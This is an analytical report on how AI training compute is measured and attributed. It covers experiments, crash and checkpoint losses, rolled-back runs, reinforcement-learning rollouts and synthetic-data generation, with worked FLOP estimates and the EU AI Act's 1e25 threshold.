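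Experiments still use compute, even when it is hard to divide among models. The institute used 4.6 times as much compute to find the recipe for Olmo 3's final run as it used for the run itself, and without those experiments it would have had to guess. Someone who budgets for a comparable project from the final-run figure alone will run out of money early, unless they can get the recipe elsewhere. The difficulty also largely disappears in totals for a whole project or company, because nobody has to assign experiments to particular models. For example, the total for the Olmo 3 family is clear, although the totals for its individual models are not.

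Until somebody finds a convincing rule for shared work, it makes sense to exclude experiments from a model's own training compute and list them separately. Morrison, Smith and Strubell ask developers to report at least a multiplier, which gives development compute as a multiple of the final run's compute. Their own logs show that a developer can calculate one even for a project with many stages.

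### What a latecomer can skip

Besides using published recipes, companies behind the frontier can hear rumours, study a rival's model or train on its outputs. Merely knowing that something is possible narrows the search. If these shortcuts save many experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of these companies' development compute.

MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not. MiniMax may also have taken a shortcut, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But MiniMax's higher share depends largely on the guess about Hailuo, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. With three companies and wide error bars, the differences could come from business models or bookkeeping.

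Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws the firmer conclusion that learning from others has not removed the cost of experimenting, since the same two Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. That is true, but the saving could still be large, because the percentage spent on experiments doesn't show the amount. Outside its final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on development compute in 2024. MiniMax spent about $110 million over its twelve months and Z.ai about $190 million. A latecomer could skip most of the leader's experiments and still have a similar percentage if its final runs were also much smaller.

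The amounts don't prove a large saving either, because the companies did not build equally capable models. Measuring how much a follower saves would require comparing what it and a leader each spent, including on experiments, to reach the same level of capability.

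## Does compute lost to failed and restarted runs count?

Even a carefully planned final run usually wastes some compute. Chips fail, training becomes unstable, and developers occasionally abandon a run. The computation lost in these ways has no effect on the released weights.

Failed and restarted runs waste chip time in four ways. A crash destroys all work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The chips then sit idle while software or engineers replace the faulty machine and load the checkpoint. When training diverges, meaning the model's prediction error climbs instead of falling, the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and discards the steps since. Some developers also abandon whole runs. Idle chips do no arithmetic, so recovery uses money and chip-hours but almost no FLOP.

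### What a crash destroys

The chips in a large run have to wait for one another at each step. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, if one chip failed, the whole job had to restart from the latest checkpoint.

Frequent checkpoints limit the damage, but each one takes time to save. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works out the best compromise with an approximation that goes back to a 1974 publication by Young. If c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures, then:

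share of time lost = c ÷ t + t ÷ (2 × M)

The term c ÷ t is the time spent saving. The other term is the work that crashes destroy. A crash is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it wipes out half an interval, and there is one crash in every period of length M. The total loss is smallest when:

t = √(2 × c × M)

At that interval the two terms are equal. The approximation works as long as failures are much rarer than checkpoints.

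Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips. In 54 days Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions, or one about every 11,000 seconds. A checkpoint of this model takes up 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could write in 2.43 seconds:

t = √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000) ≈ 231 seconds

share of time lost = 2.43 ÷ 231 + 231 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 1.05% + 1.05% = 2.1%

If Meta saved checkpoints at the best interval, the chips spent half of that 2.1 per cent repeating arithmetic and the other half waiting for saves to finish. Only the repeated arithmetic is lost compute, so the share lost is about 1 per cent.

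Epoch AI describes the 2.1 per cent as covering recovery too, but the formula has no term for it. Epoch AI separately estimates that reloading a checkpoint takes about five minutes. Over 419 interruptions, that adds up to 35 hours, or 2.7 per cent of the 54 days. By these estimates, the chips were idle during recovery for more than twice as long as they spent repeating work.

The loss grows with the square root of both the saving time and the number of chips. If each save had taken a minute, the best interval would have been 19 minutes and the loss about 10 per cent, half of it from repeated work. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would crash every half hour and lose about 5 per cent even with the fast saves. Five-minute recoveries would take up more of that cluster's time, about a seventh. Epoch AI proposes keeping copies of each chip's state in the memory of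 other chips, which would cut a save to about 0.3 seconds and avoid reloading from storage. If developers adopt this, crashes should waste only a small share of compute even in much larger runs.

### How often large runs stop

Training went much less smoothly for OPT-175B, a 2022 model that Meta built to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures, and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The team replaced over 100 machines, although the run used only 992 chips. The team also published its logbook, from which a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), counts more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. For Llama 3.1 405B, the survey gives 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, and attributes 78 per cent of the failures to hardware.

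BLOOM, which is almost the same size as OPT-175B, lost only one or two chips a week, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Dividing chip-hours by interruptions makes the runs comparable:

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B, two-week period | 992 | More than 40 | Under 8,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 419 unplanned in 54 days | 51,000 |
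| K2 | 480 | Almost weekly | About 80,000 |

The BLOOM and K2 rows count only hardware failures, so the comparison is rough. Still, Llama's chips don't seem to have been less reliable than BLOOM's. Meta had hundreds of interruptions because it used more than forty times as many chips. OPT-175B's failures were unusually frequent, because of either bad luck or a bad cluster.

Reports from 2025 give fewer numbers. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, gives an "effective" pretraining time of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion-parameter model. The real time was slightly longer because of hardware failures on the new cluster and time spent queuing behind other users' jobs, but the report doesn't give the difference. The chips may have been running those other jobs during the queuing, so the effective time is a better starting point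 than the calendar time for estimating Salamandra's compute.

### Steps that the developer takes back

A crash loses at most the work done since the last checkpoint, but a divergence can lose more, because the latest checkpoint may already contain the problem. When OPT-175B diverged, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint where certain internal indicators still looked healthy. This could mean skipping several newer checkpoints.

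The team also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, saw progress stall and switched back. Those steps count as lost only if the team returned to an earlier checkpoint. If it continued from the weights they produced, they are part of the final model's training.

When the training loss spiked, the developers of the Falcon models returned to the last checkpoint before the spike and skipped a billion tokens of data, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). Training the largest Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, on a billion tokens takes about 1.1e21 FLOP. An analyst who uses the whole dataset's size in the architecture formula will count the skipped tokens, although the final weights never learned from them. This overcount is negligible unless a run has hundreds of such spikes.

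Some runs hardly diverge. BLOOM had a single loss spike and recovered quickly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B had few loss spikes and that Meta never had to intervene to correct a divergence.

Abandoned runs are the hardest loss to measure. The Allen Institute's figures for Olmo 3, for example, combine failed runs and experiments in one total. The two are also hard to tell apart. *HLAT* (2024), a report on a language model trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, describes an earlier run of more than 600 billion tokens as experimental. The same operations would have been an abandoned run if another developer had intended to release the resulting model and then given up on it.

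### Two correct estimates of one run

The hardware method can include lost work, but the architecture method leaves it out when applied to the tokens that produced the final weights. Suppose a developer runs 3,200 H100s for 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation whenever they are training. The chips are idle for 5 of those days and spend another 5 on steps that are lost in crashes or rolled back by the developer.

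- The architecture method covers the 90 days of work that survive in the model and gives 9.8e24 FLOP.
- The hardware method, applied to the 95 days of training, gives 1.04e25 FLOP.
- Applied to all 100 days, the hardware method gives 1.09e25 FLOP.

The first two figures are correct. One is the compute behind the final weights and the other is all the arithmetic the chips did, and the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP lies between them. The third is a mistake, because it counts operations that idle chips never performed. An analyst can easily make this mistake when a company publishes its total chip-hours together with a utilisation figure measured while training was going well. In the experimental run that *HLAT* describes, the system was up only 77.8 per cent of the time because engineers had to restart it by hand, so the same mistake would overstate that run's operations by 28 per cent. Automatic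 recovery raised uptime to 98.8 per cent in the main run, where the error would be about 1 per cent. K2's developers kept four spare machines idle beside the sixty in use, and including the spares would add 7 per cent to the operation count.

The utilisation figure can also account for the lost compute. If the developer divides the useful work by the most work the chips could have done in 100 days, utilisation is 36 per cent instead of 40, and the hardware method gives 9.8e24 as well. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use unless the period and the work it covers are also stated.

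For OPT-175B the gap is much larger. If the model trained on 300 billion tokens, the length of its learning-rate schedule, the architecture method gives:

6 × 175e9 × 300e9 ≈ 3.2e23 FLOP

Its 992 chips reached up to 147 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed they would have needed 25 days, but the restarts stretched over two months. Sixty days at full speed would come to 7.6e23 FLOP, 2.4 times the total for 25 days. Lost work explains only part of the difference. The chips also sat idle during restarts and may often have run below their best speed. If the team recomputed intermediate results to save memory, that would have added up to a third to the operations per token.

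Llama 3.1 405B lost a far smaller share of its run than OPT-175B did. But 1 per cent of its 3.8e25 FLOP is about 4e23, so it probably lost more compute to crashes than the total used to produce OPT-175B's final weights.

### What the three rules say

| Loss | Parameter-update rule | Capability rule | Whole-project rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work destroyed by a crash | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Idle time during recovery | No operations to count | No operations to count | Adds cost but no compute |
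| Steps rolled back after a divergence | No | Unclear, probably no | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | No | No, if only people learned from them | Yes |

Training steps lost in a crash did update weights, but in a copy of the model that no longer exists, so the parameter-update rule excludes them. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude discarded branches, but neither says whether work lost in a crash counts. The Forum excludes recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable, and that reason applies equally to steps repeated after a crash.

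The hardware method, which Erben and colleagues recommend to regulators, counts lost work unless somebody subtracts it. They consider the effect minimal and cite a 1 per cent reduction in utilisation for Llama 3. The drop is one percentage point, from 41 to about 40 per cent, so the relative loss is about 2 per cent, still far below the 20 per cent of compute that they would let developers leave untracked.

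The capability rule gives different answers under different EU texts. Under Recital 111, compute counts if it was intended to improve the model, which is true of every training step, including those a crash later destroys. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines instead tell developers to count compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, and destroyed steps contribute nothing. The guidelines don't mention crashes, but they exempt compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, which seems to cover a rollback that taught engineers to lower the learning rate. They also accept estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so crash losses on the scale of Llama 3's make no practical difference.

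There is a strong case for leaving lost compute out of a model's total. If it counted, two developers could train identical models from the same recipe, and the one with less reliable hardware would report more compute even though the extra operations had not made its model more capable. For cost estimates, there is a strong case for including lost compute, because a new developer's chips will fail too and its budget has to cover the expected losses.

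### Branches that survive in part

Suppose a developer trains on 6 trillion tokens, finds that the data has been poor since the 4-trillion mark, returns to the checkpoint saved there and continues to 10 trillion. The chips have processed 12 trillion tokens. The parameter-update rule gives a clear answer if one traces the final weights back through their checkpoints: 10 trillion tokens count and 2 trillion don't. The early part of the abandoned branch counts because the final model grew out of it. (If the checkpoint becomes the start of a different model, the question is how to count inherited compute.)

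Averaging model weights makes this question harder. At each stage of post-training, Meta averaged the weights of Llama 3 models from experiments with different data and settings. Erben and colleagues would count the separate compute used for each model in an average. Under that rule, an experiment's separate compute counts in full if its weights enter the average, even if they barely change the result, but doesn't count at all if the developer drops the experiment.

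It is also unclear whether to count both runs when a developer trains two versions side by side and releases the better one. Under the parameter-update rule, only the released version counts. The Commission wants developers to count rejected samples of non-public synthetic data, because generating them all was necessary to select the best. By the same reasoning the rejected run would count, but one could also call the comparison a lesson learnt by humans, which is exempt. BLOOM's developers made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they fine-tuned for 13 billion tokens and kept the checkpoint with the best test results. Any steps after that checkpoint did not change the released model, but they helped show which checkpoint to keep.

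A branch can also influence the final model without contributing any weights. Meta split off a copy of Llama 3 during pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code. If the copy had all 405 billion parameters, this took about 2.4e24 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the main run. Meta used this code expert to collect human annotations and write training examples for the released models. The parameter-update rule excludes the branch's training, while the whole-project rule includes it. Under the capability rule, the answer depends on whether the branch is classed as a discarded version, a teacher or a source of synthetic data, and it was arguably all three.

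## How are post-training and reinforcement learning counted?

Post-training used to account for only a small part of training compute, similar to the few per cent by which crashes and rollbacks change the total in a well-run project. Analysts could leave it out with little error. That changed when developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In this process, the model writes large amounts of text and then learns from some of it.

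### Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a much smaller scale. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token. *SLAI T-Rex* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on post-training DeepSeek-V4 models, describes one difference from pretraining: the software masks the prompt, so that only errors in the answer change the weights. Masking saves almost no arithmetic, because the model still processes the prompt and the error signal still passes back through it. The token count in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens should therefore include both prompts and answers.

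Preference optimisation costs a little more per token. In a common version, a frozen copy of the model processes the same pairs of answers for comparison, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6. Erben and colleagues work this out for Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1 405B:

8 × 405e9 × 150e6 ≈ 5e20 FLOP

That is about one eighty-thousandth of the compute used for the original model. It raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

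### What a rollout costs

Reinforcement learning for reasoning repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to each problem. They can run to thousands of tokens each.
2. A grader scores them, for instance by checking the final answer against a known solution or by running tests on a piece of code.
3. The training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of problems.

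Generating a token once and training on it once takes 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 for generation and 6 for training. If the grader is also a model, it uses additional compute.

Developers often discard rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, wrote 16 answers to each question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). Its training method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison teaches the model nothing, and a developer may drop the whole group. Developers may also train on the same rollouts several times, because generating new ones is slow. If g is the number of tokens generated for each token kept, and p the number of training passes over the kept tokens, then:

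FLOP per kept token ≈ parameters × (2 × g + 6 × p)

The table gives the cost in FLOP per parameter for each kept token.

| Case | Generating | Training | Total | Share spent on generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout kept and used once | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| Half discarded | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| Seven in eight discarded | 16 | 6 | 22 | 73% |
| Every rollout kept and used four times | 2 | 24 | 26 | 8% |

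An analyst who knows only the number of distinct tokens the model learned from, and counts 6 FLOP per parameter for each, captures three quarters of the compute in the first case and about a quarter in the last two. Some software also runs the model over the finished rollouts to record each token's probability, which adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, is the extreme case, because generating a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. For each position, its network suggested moves, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explored the positions that could follow, running the network again along the way. The search found better moves than the network had first suggested, and the network learned from them. A language model developer would have to generate about 1,600 rollouts for each one it kept to reach the same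 ratio.

Erben and colleagues count a game-playing program's whole search, including lines of play the program rejected. By analogy, discarded rollouts should also count under their rule, even though no weight update uses them. That seems right, because nobody can tell which rollouts will be useful before the model generates them. But they argue against counting synthetic data partly because rejection rates vary too much to give a consistent compute figure per sample, and rejection rates also vary in reinforcement learning.

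### From 1 per cent to a fifth

Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That puts pretraining's share at about 99 per cent, the upper end of the 90 to 99 per cent range that Epoch AI gives for when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. At that ratio, Llama 3.1 405B, which had 3.8e25 FLOP of pretraining, would have had about 4e23 FLOP of post-training. This is an estimate from the general ratio, not a figure from Meta.

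DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had a much larger share. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts its reinforcement learning at about 6e23 FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens, roughly 20 per cent of the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. The estimate agrees with the formula if DeepSeek used every rollout exactly once. With 37 billion active parameters:

8 × 37e9 × 2e12 ≈ 5.9e23 FLOP

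The total would be 3.7e23 if DeepSeek had discarded half of those tokens, and 1.0e24 if it had trained on all of them twice. Epoch AI also gives the share as a fifth for R1-Zero, so it is unclear whether the estimate covers one training run or two.

The capability gain was large for the compute. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps. Reinforcement learning used 6e23 FLOP, only about 15 per cent of R1's total. That is within the 20 per cent allowance that Erben and colleagues propose, so a developer would not have to report the stage that turned V3 into a reasoning model unless a regulator asked.

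Other reasoning models used far less compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which also descends from Llama 3.1 405B, used about 1e23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for reasoning, under 1 per cent of the original model's pretraining compute. For Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimated 460 million tokens of reinforcement learning (90 steps × 64 problems × 8 rollouts × 10,000 tokens). At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 4e19 FLOP, under 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute. Including the compute used to generate the tokens would raise the total to about 5e19 FLOP.

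Both models were first fine-tuned on reasoning written by stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's model, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's). A low share of reinforcement learning can therefore mean that another developer had already done most of it. Epoch AI concedes that what counts as "reasoning compute" is ambiguous, since supervised fine-tuning can also teach reasoning. Pretraining may teach it too. SiliconANGLE reports that the company formerly called xAI extended the initial training run of Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, with an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning, before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

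The share can also rise without any increase in post-training. In an illustration based on GPT-4.5, Epoch AI starts with a model that uses $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. A newer recipe then reaches the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training rises from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining because pretraining has shrunk. Epoch AI thinks something like this happened with GPT-5, whose final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

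### What OpenAI and xAI claim

In its announcement of the reasoning model o3, OpenAI (2025) claims "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI takes "training compute" here to mean compute for reinforcement learning only. A chart from the launch event shows an early version of o1, o3's predecessor, scoring about 25 per cent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart showed total training compute, that early version could hardly have solved any of the problems.

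The tenfold increase OpenAI reported from o1 to o3 doesn't show how much compute o3's reinforcement learning took unless the figure for o1 is known. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, the model it probably started from. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* assumes 1 per cent for o1 as an illustration, which gives 10 per cent for o3. If the figure for o1 was close to 10 per cent, reinforcement learning for o3 took about as much compute as pretraining.

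xAI's announcement *Grok 4* (2025) says the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. A chart from the launch video, which Ord reproduces, suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal amounts of compute. Reports comparing Grok 4 with other models use different baselines. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. R&D World reports that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said it was ten times as much as for any rival model, and that Elon Musk described a tenfold increase in training as a whole from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

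Musk's version is hard to reconcile with the chart. Reinforcement learning that uses as much compute as pretraining only doubles the total, so a tenfold increase would require Grok 4's pretraining to be about five times Grok 3's. xAI's announcement credits reinforcement learning and mentions no such increase in pretraining.

It also matters whether "pretraining scale" means equal operations or equal chip-time, because utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoints of the utilisation ranges Denain and Wu assume in their main text, reinforcement learning would use only 44 per cent as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip-time. With the lower range in their appendix, it would use 14 per cent as many.

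Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further sharply increases the total. In Ord's illustration, raising reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9 per cent. A tenfold increase from parity takes the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity.

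Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. In its mathematical model of how best to divide a fixed compute budget, pretraining always receives the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. These results are theoretical, and companies may divide their compute differently.

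### Open models in 2026

According to logs the Allen Institute published in 2026, the final post-training runs for Olmo 3 took 138,000 GPU-hours, about 10 per cent of the 1.35 million used for pretraining and mid-training. Reinforcement learning accounted for five sixths of those 138,000 hours.

Even with good logs, final runs are hard to separate from experiments in post-training. *Olmo 3* reports that the institute tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. If only one of the four runs went on to the next stage, three quarters of the roughly 37,000 GPU-hours were spent on experiments. The institute's figure of $2.75 million for the cost of the model includes all four runs, because it covers every day on the cluster.

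| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before late 2024 | 1% | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI o1 | Under 10%, reasoning training only | Outside guess |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20%, reinforcement learning only | Outside estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1%, reinforcement learning only | Published chip-hours, assumed utilisation |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01%, reinforcement learning only | Published steps, guessed length |
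| OpenAI o3 | Ten times o1's share, if pretraining was equal | Company claim |
| Grok 4 | About 100%, reinforcement learning only | Company claim |
| Olmo 3 | 10% | Developer's logs, in GPU-hours |

DeepSeek has since adopted a post-training method that is hard to summarize with a single percentage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate models for several domains, such as mathematics and coding, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained one final model to imitate these specialists on text the final model generated. If the specialist is the same size as the final model, this last stage takes about 10 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to generate the text, 2 to run the specialist on it and 6 to train the final model.

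If four specialist teacher models each used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, including them would add 40 per cent to the pretraining figure. Counting only the final model's own training would omit that compute. The correct count depends on whether compute used to train teacher models should be included in the student's total.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and practice environments, and none to new training methods. If DeepSeek's own assessment is right, the number of rollouts is a poor measure of how much post-training improved the model, because the same number produces a better model when the tasks are better.

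### Why the estimates are weak

The hardware method works less well for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because utilisation is low and variable. The model generates each rollout one token at a time, and its chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Some rollouts are also much longer than others, so chips may sit idle until the last one finishes.

Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for Llama-Nemotron's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.5e23 FLOP. Denain and Wu's range of 5 to 20 per cent gives 2.5e22 to 1.0e23 FLOP. Nvidia used 8-bit numbers to generate responses and 16-bit numbers to update the weights, so no single peak speed applies to the whole run.

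The same uncertainty affects cost. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would require utilisation of about 34 per cent, roughly what DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3. At 20 per cent utilisation the cost would be $1.7 million, and at 5 per cent it would be $6.7 million, more than DeepSeek reported for the whole official training of V3. A stage that takes a fifth as many operations as pretraining can therefore cost as much as pretraining.

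Utilisation can be lower still when the model uses tools. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. Supervised fine-tuning took 240 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 1,536. The model wrote 12,800 rollouts (100 steps, 16 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt), at an average of about 7 GPU-minutes each. If each rollout had been 131,000 tokens long, the maximum for the fine-tuning examples, an H100 at peak speed could do the arithmetic for one in about 10 seconds by the short formula, which would put utilisation near 2 per cent. The estimate would be higher if it included the arithmetic for comparing each token with so many others, and lower if the rollouts were shorter.

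The architecture method requires the number and length of the rollouts, which developers often leave out. For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI had the number of rollouts but read their average length off a chart. The number of training steps can't replace the number of rollouts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on a small research agent, reports matching an earlier system with 13.6 times fewer training steps but only 6.8 times fewer rollouts, so comparing steps would overstate the saving by a factor of two.

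A single step can also use a lot of compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL* (2026) reports that one reinforcement learning step on DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, took 50 minutes on 512 chips, or 427 chip-hours. A thousand such steps would take 427,000 chip-hours. But this figure comes from an engineering test, and another developer's steps might contain far more or far fewer tokens.

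When a model practises writing software or playing a game, CPUs run the code or the game, and the usual compute count leaves them out. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists about 9,500 CPU-core-hours and 4,200 GPU-hours for one group of experiments. A CPU core performs very roughly 1e11 FLOP/s, against 3.1e14 for an A100 GPU, so those core-hours would add less than a thousandth to the GPUs' capacity. Running a program or loading a web page also involves little floating-point arithmetic. Leaving out CPU work therefore hardly changes the FLOP count of most projects (numerical simulations are an exception), but it can hide a large part of the cost and why GPUs were idle.

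*KPHarness* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, illustrates several of these problems. During reinforcement learning, 8 of 32 chips generated rollouts and the other 24 updated the weights, so an accurate hardware estimate would need a separate utilisation figure for each group. The reported total of 14,800 GPU-hours is a lower bound, because launches that failed early left no logs. The paper counts 233,499 steps in the game environments separately and gives no FLOP figure for them.

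### Training and answering

A deployed model also writes long chains of reasoning, at the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI calls this "test-time compute" and distinguishes it from "train-time compute", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. Erben and colleagues exclude it from the training total when a deployed model answers customers, but they include the same techniques when a developer uses them during training, such as when the model writes a chain of reasoning as a rollout. Grok 4 Heavy, the premium version of Grok 4, considers several hypotheses in parallel, which uses more compute per answer but adds nothing to the training total.

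Excluding the compute used to answer users' questions keeps the training total from growing as the model is used, but also makes the total a worse guide to what the model can do. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 at its highest setting scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI uses this comparison to argue that an operation of reasoning training achieves far more than an additional operation of pretraining. But o1 also used more compute for each answer. In Ord's analysis of two Claude models, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, and much less came from reinforcement learning itself. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

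Some systems change their weights while answering. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) examines two small models that train briefly on each visual puzzle before solving it. This test-time training took about 3,700 of the study's 4,900 GPU-hours, or 76 per cent, and pretraining took the rest. The split partly reflects the study's design, since the researchers tested each pretrained model with several test-time training budgets. If a product worked this way and discarded the changed weights after each answer, the computation would be part of serving users, even though it consists of ordinary training steps. Recital 111 of the AI Act would exclude this computation because the recital covers only work done before deployment.

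After training its model, *KPHarness* improved the software around it through repeated trials in a game, without changing any weights. The parameter-update rule excludes this work even if it takes place before release. The capability rule might include it, depending on whether the surrounding software counts as part of the model.

The boundary is hardest to apply when a company trains on its deployed model's output. Suppose a company trains the next version of its chatbot on a selection of the answers the current version gave users. The 6 FLOP per parameter used to train on each token count towards the new version. It is doubtful whether the 2 FLOP per parameter used to generate each token should also count. The company used them to serve a customer and would have done so even if it had never trained another model, which is a good reason to leave them out. If the company instead has the model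 write ten extra answers to a user's question only to score them for training, those are ordinary rollouts and should count.

Leaving out the original answers gives companies with many users an advantage. If a developer keeps one token in eight, a private training run uses 22 FLOP per parameter for each kept token. A company that took the same text from its product would report 6, although the resulting models could be equally capable. To make the two figures comparable, the company would have to state how many tokens its deployed model wrote to supply the training data, including rejected tokens.

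## Does generating synthetic data count?

Developers also run models purely to write training data. Erben and colleagues divide the compute behind such synthetic data into three parts: training the model that writes it (the generator), running the generator, and training the new model on the data. Every rule counts the new model's training, and the generator's own training raises the same question as a teacher's training in distillation. The dispute here is over running the generator, which the parameter-update rule usually leaves out and the two wider rules include.

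### How developers make it

One way to generate synthetic data is to have a model write new text from a short instruction. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises. The information in such text comes mostly from the generator, so a weak model will write poor textbooks.

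Rephrasing starts from an existing web page. The generator might turn it into questions and answers, give it the tone of a lesson or pack the information more densely. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rephrasing gives broader coverage than writing from scratch and takes less compute. This is probably because the page supplies the facts, so a small generator is enough. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, says the BeyondWeb researchers found diminishing returns from generators above about 3 billion parameters.

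Developers often want worked solutions for mathematics and science. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how Nvidia built part of a public dataset by having Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generate multiple-choice questions with step-by-step solutions. The models generated the questions over several rounds, starting from high-quality mathematics and science texts.

The developer then filters the output, for example by removing duplicates, poor writing and solutions with the wrong final answer. Filtering can multiply the compute needed for each example that remains.

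### The cost of a kept token

Let G be the generator's active parameters, T the number of tokens the developer keeps, and a the acceptance rate, the share of generated tokens that survive filtering. Then:

generation compute ≈ 2 × G × T ÷ a

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9e24 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and a generator with 30 billion active parameters wrote them. If the developer kept everything, generation took:

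2 × 30e9 × 2e12 = 1.2e23 FLOP

If the developer kept one token in ten, the generator had to write 20 trillion tokens, which raises the generation compute tenfold to 1.2e24 FLOP. Training on the 2 trillion kept tokens takes the same amount (6 × 100e9 × 2e12).

| Share kept | Tokens generated | Generation (FLOP) | Compared with training on the kept tokens | Pretraining plus generation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
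| All | 2 trillion | 1.2e23 | 10% | 9.1e24 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 trillion | 2.4e23 | 20% | 9.2e24 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 trillion | 1.2e24 | 100% | 1.02e25 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 trillion | 1.2e25 | 1,000% | 2.1e25 |

When one in ten tokens is kept, generation pushes the model over the EU's threshold of 1e25. For a new model with N active parameters that trains on each kept token once, the ratio in the fourth column is G ÷ (3 × N × a). Generation therefore matters most when a large generator produces data for a small model. It matters less when the model trains on the same data several times, because the data is generated only once.

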